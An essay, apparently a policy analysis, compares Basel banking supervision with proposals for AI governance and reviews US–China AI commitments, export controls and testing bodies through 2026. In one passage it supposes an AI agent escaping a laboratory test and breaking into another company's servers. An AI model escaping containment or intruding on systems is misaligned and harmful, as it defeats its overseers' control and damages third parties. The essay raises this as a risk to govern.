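Several proposals for governing AI take financial regulators as a model. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, who include Snidal and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible international bodies. The one closest to the Basel Committee would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check whether they did. One model for this body was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force checks whether countries have adopted suitable rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

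The paper ranks the options for monitoring by how intrusive they are. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body could review their regulations, as the Task Force does. Or inspectors could visit data centres, somewhat as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. More intrusive methods are harder to agree on. The paper says little about rivalry between the great powers, but it calls adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult" and suggests it might be more feasible between lesser rivals.

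Mehta's paper, published in July 2026, borrows from Basel III in much more detail. It deals with models that companies use internally, often before they release them, and finds a counterpart for six parts of the banking framework:

| In banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
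| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on compute, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills" for closing a failing bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at central banks | Government experts who can check companies' claims |

The first row is the core of the plan. Its counterpart to risk-weighted assets multiplies a model's training compute by two fractions, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can affect. In the paper's invented example, a company trains a research assistant with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its autonomy is put at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15:

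3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The regulator puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, although the model initially seemed to fall below that threshold. The company has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so the regulator takes the top of each estimated range, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵.

The model then has to pass two more tests. Experts have spent 1,680 hours trying to make it misbehave, but the company's own staff worked 1,200 of those hours, which are counted at only 30%. After similar discounts for the outside testers, 588 hours remain, short of the 1,000 required for the strictest tier. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company must disconnect the model from the software that feeds its products until an independent audit, and may not give the model more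 users or tools in the meantime.

The best part of the design is the rule that secrecy makes requirements stricter. The Basel reviewers did something similar when they made China show that a gap in its rules was harmless. Mehta also expects companies to manipulate the numbers, and proposes standard tables for the two fractions. The tables would work like Basel's output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirements.

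The two fractions have a weakness, however, because they are relative. A model's autonomy is measured against the most autonomous system observed in the industry, so if every company doubles its systems' autonomy, the fractions stay the same although the danger has grown. Secrecy between rivals makes this worse. If the most autonomous system is in a Chinese laboratory that American officials know nothing about, they will measure against the wrong system, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with a secret American system.

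Mehta does not name China or say how it would fit in. He or she hopes for common minimum standards among "the U.S., EU, and a third major jurisdiction", each with its own regulator and recognising the others' assessments. In the United States, companies would report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs export controls. Mehta would also use export controls to discourage countries from staying out. That may work on smaller countries, but China is already under those controls. American officials would also have to accept safety scores from a government whose figures they can't check. The plan is much better developed as a way for one country to supervise its own companies than as an international system.

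*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* deals with the rivalry more directly, though it doesn't model its proposal on finance. It suggests that the United States and China negotiate a few standards in a small group, with or without American allies. China might not want to join a group made up mostly of those allies, so the two countries might have to meet alone. The paper expects the main obstacle to be American suspicion that China manipulates international bodies. Its plan also relies on the American safety institute, whose priorities have since changed.

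Klein and Patrick doubt that any single institution could govern AI, and expect several with different members and tasks. Banking already works this way. The Basel Committee compares rules, the IMF looks at supervision, and American inspectors read audit files under a separate agreement. For AI, China could belong to a group that compares written rules while the United States and its allies inspect each other's laboratories. Klein and Patrick warn that rivals may pick whichever body suits them or set up competing ones.

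Starting with allies alone makes decisions easier, but Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring in others later. The Basel Committee was such a club until 2009, but China was then weak enough in banking to accept rules it had done little to write, whereas it is already one of the two leaders in AI.

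## What the United States and China have accepted on AI so far

The United States and China have endorsed a few statements about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither has promised the other that it will write a common technical rule into its law, and neither appears to have let the other's officials review its AI rules. China did both in banking within five years of joining the Basel Committee.

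| Kind of commitment | What the two governments have accepted on AI |
|---|---|
| Statements | Several, including the Bletchley Declaration (2023); human control of nuclear weapons (2024); human involvement in military decisions (2026, by the American account) |
| Channels | Talks in Geneva (2024, since lapsed); a dialogue and an incident channel (agreed September 2026) |
| Technical standards | Work on voluntary standards in an international committee |
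| Outside review | Apparently nothing |

### Early statements and a channel that lapsed

The United States and China have both endorsed general statements on AI, including the G20's principles in 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the Declaration at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and that developers have a particular responsibility to test them. The Declaration contains no threshold, test or deadline, so nobody could show that a government had broken it. As when it joined the Basel Committee, China was one of many participants and made no concession to Washington.

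The two governments held their first bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither government probably had to change much to accept it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision and they did not agree on any way to check compliance.

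The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical skill or authority over advanced models. That is plausible but hard to test. The new administration also revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety, so it might have ended the talks even with better-qualified delegates.

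### A dialogue with two names

President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement by the time Asia Society wrote in June. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treats his remark as a sign that the two sides are moving closer. Neither government seems to have published such a protocol.

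American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at the end of it each government announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ in their wording:

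| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings about | SI incidents | AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term, but the Chinese announcement does not use it. The officials probably mean the same thing, but researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would not include an accident with an ordinary model.

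The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on. Bessent said on 10 November that they would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

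These details determine whether the channel is useful. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American company's servers, the laboratory would have to tell its own government, which would have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Someone in Washington would then have to receive the warning and have the power to act on it. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that reveals what its best model can do. A common definition of a serious incident would make it harder to stay silent, but the two sides have not published one.

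The two militaries are further along. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

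Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the September round of the AI dialogue. The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether it took place, and no results have come to light.

### An agreement that only one side has described

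Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions involving AI. This would go further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

Bessent also described it in two ways that don't quite match. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would forbid a warship's defences from shooting down incoming missiles without an order, while the second might allow it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how it would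 be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent may well be right about what the leaders said, because summaries of such meetings are short and leave things out. But Beijing could deny the agreement without contradicting its own account. The human-control rule is therefore much weaker evidence of Chinese commitment than the notices China's banking regulator issued in 2013, which were public and binding on Chinese banks.

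### Standards that nobody has to apply

The two countries have worked together for longer on technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI. Both countries' national standards bodies take part, and the American one provides the secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. It doesn't set limits on model capabilities.

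As in Basel, the experts who write ISO standards negotiate a text that has no legal force. But countries that help write an ISO standard don't promise to adopt it or to let others check whether they have, and companies can ignore it unless a law or a customer requires it.

China has also been promoting its own institutions. Asia Society lists a Global AI Governance Initiative from 2023 and an action plan from 2025. It also lists a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, which Xi promoted to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry said, three days after the state visit to Washington, that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that China was also ready to keep talking to the United States. Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

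So Washington is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai, or to give the UN much power over American companies. Daniel Drezner wrongly expected China to bring about rival standards in banking, each with its own sponsor. His prediction may be more accurate for AI, where China has more power and had no established committee to join.

### American tests of Chinese models

Contact between the two countries' testing bodies could be a step toward outside review, but they have had very little. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government agency. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in February 2025. The network does not test models, though several of its members do. Asia Society finds that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously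 with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

Individual scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two senior figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have signed joint statements with Western researchers on "red lines" that AI should not cross. These statements do not bind any government, but the signatories would be useful in official talks.

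The nearest thing to outside review is CAISI's assessment of Chinese companies' models, which is one-sided. CAISI can do this without Beijing's permission because some of these companies release their models for anyone to download. In the Basel reviews, the Chinese regulator could answer the reviewers and correct its rules before it received a grade, but Chinese companies have no such part in CAISI's assessments. Asia Society calls some of the American assessments politicised. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being, so they may have become less useful to outsiders.

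### Chips and models that each side withholds

While they negotiate about AI risks, both governments restrict what the other can get. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China because companies need them to train and run powerful models. Nvidia's H200 is currently the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, according to TechRadar.

A ban on chip sales leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can still rent computing power from a data centre in a third country. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip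 row* adds that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has strong leverage because it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths and had suspended some of its own export bans as part of a trade truce.

The dispute did not stop the summit or the talk of cooperation on AI, so dialogue and chip controls can coexist, at least for a while. Similarly, audit inspections continued in 2022 when Washington first restricted advanced chips. But the Shenzhen summit produced no major breakthrough, so it isn't a demanding test of whether dialogue can survive the controls.

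Access to American chips might also be a weaker reward for cooperation than it looks, because China may prefer to make its own. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is years behind. He has reason to play down what American companies lose from the controls, but his remark fits Beijing's policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology.

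Washington has restricted models as well. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export regulations to bar "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. It feared that adversaries would "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Taken literally, such an order covers British safety researchers as well as Chinese intelligence officers. Asia Society suggests that the ban may have pushed other countries towards Chinese models they can download and run themselves. Such an order would also make it illegal for Chinese officials to test the model, even if both governments wanted a mutual review.

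China's controls have a different purpose. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, must approve generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The agency also controls online information, so a foreign model would have to satisfy China's censors as well as its security experts.

In the CNBC interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent also said that a technological lead for American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two views are compatible, but the second limits what American negotiators can offer, because showing China how American models work could shrink the lead.

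### Who would sit at the table

Bank supervisors generally have both expertise and authority. Asia Society argues that neither the United States nor China has an equivalent for AI, because the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with power over them. It calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap."

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can test advanced models | CAISI; the nuclear security agency, for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other members of CnAISDA |
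| Have regulatory or security powers | Commerce Department, National Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration, security ministries |
| Led the September 2026 dialogue | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI knows more about testing these models than any other part of the American government. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it can't stop a release. Its position in Washington is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic.

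An executive order of June 2026 gives security agencies a larger role. Developers may offer the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and the agencies will use a secret test of the model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The secrecy is understandable, because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do. But secrecy also makes it harder to agree on a common standard with China, since American officials can hardly negotiate a shared threshold while hiding their own.

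China's foreign ministry can speak about AI abroad but has no power over the agencies that regulate it at home. Those agencies have overlapping tasks. One controls online content, another industrial policy, and a third economic planning, and the army and the security services have their own interests. None of them specialises in the risks of frontier models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a plausible partner for technical talks, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025.

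Bessent and He have political influence, and they already know each other from the trade negotiations. That should make the new dialogue harder to ignore than the Geneva talks were. Both are economic officials, though, and Bessent has a small staff. Asia Society says it will watch whether the Chinese team includes Zeng Yi, a respected AI safety scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a sign of how Beijing means to approach the talks. Neither side has a public list of technical delegates.

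The argument about institutions can explain only part of the problem. American audit inspectors had the skill and legal authority to do their work, yet China kept its auditors' files closed to them until Congress threatened Chinese companies' listings. Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental. Better institutions would help two governments carry out an agreement they want, but wanting an agreement might be what leads governments to build those institutions.

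### Where the published positions overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which Ding helped to write, compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found overlap on several subjects, including concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether outsiders can understand how they reach decisions. These concerns are mostly about ordinary AI products, and rivals can discuss them without revealing much.

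GCSP looks at more dangerous uses and compares a wider group of countries. It finds the same four fears in many of their documents: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. It also finds similar ideas about what to do:

- **Which models to watch.** A Chinese framework and an American draft bill both pay special attention to models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations or more.
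- **Testing.** The American executive order invites testing before release, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own policy requires it.
- **Reporting.** New York's law gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reports.

Most of this would count for little in a Basel-style review, which considers only binding rules. The American bill was a discussion draft, the executive order is voluntary, and the reporting law is a state law, so American negotiators can't offer it to China as a federal commitment. On the Chinese side, the framework comes from a standards committee, and a laboratory's policy binds only that laboratory. The overlap shows that officials and experts in both countries recognise similar dangers, but it is much weaker evidence of what either government would require of its own companies.

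Cyberattacks come up in nearly every document and are the subject on which both governments have the clearest worries. They are also one of the hardest subjects to discuss, because American officials accuse China of hacking American infrastructure and of copying American models by training on their answers. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks might be an easier start, since neither government wants such weapons to spread to others. The American nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, in a top-secret setting. The agency and Anthropic then developed a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other AI developers. That method might be safer to share with China than the test results, though even a filter gives some hint of what its designers consider dangerous.

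### Frontier AI on the Basel Committee's agenda

Bank supervisors have begun to discuss frontier AI in a forum that both countries already belong to. On 19–20 May 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) discussed what recent AI models mean for banks' cyber security. Its members noted that these models could help banks find weaknesses in their systems, but criminals could use them to attack faster and on a larger scale. They agreed to keep watching developments and share what they learn as supervisors.

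This was only an exchange of views, one item on an agenda that also covered private credit, cryptoassets and extreme weather. The Committee did not propose a standard on AI. But its members, unlike the AI testing institutes, have legal power over the companies they supervise. If a new model can find flaws in banking software within hours, a supervisor can order banks to repair such flaws faster, without needing anything from the model's developer. American and Chinese supervisors could discuss this with little risk to either country's secrets, provided they don't describe flaws that banks have yet to fix. But they have no power over which models an AI company trains or releases.
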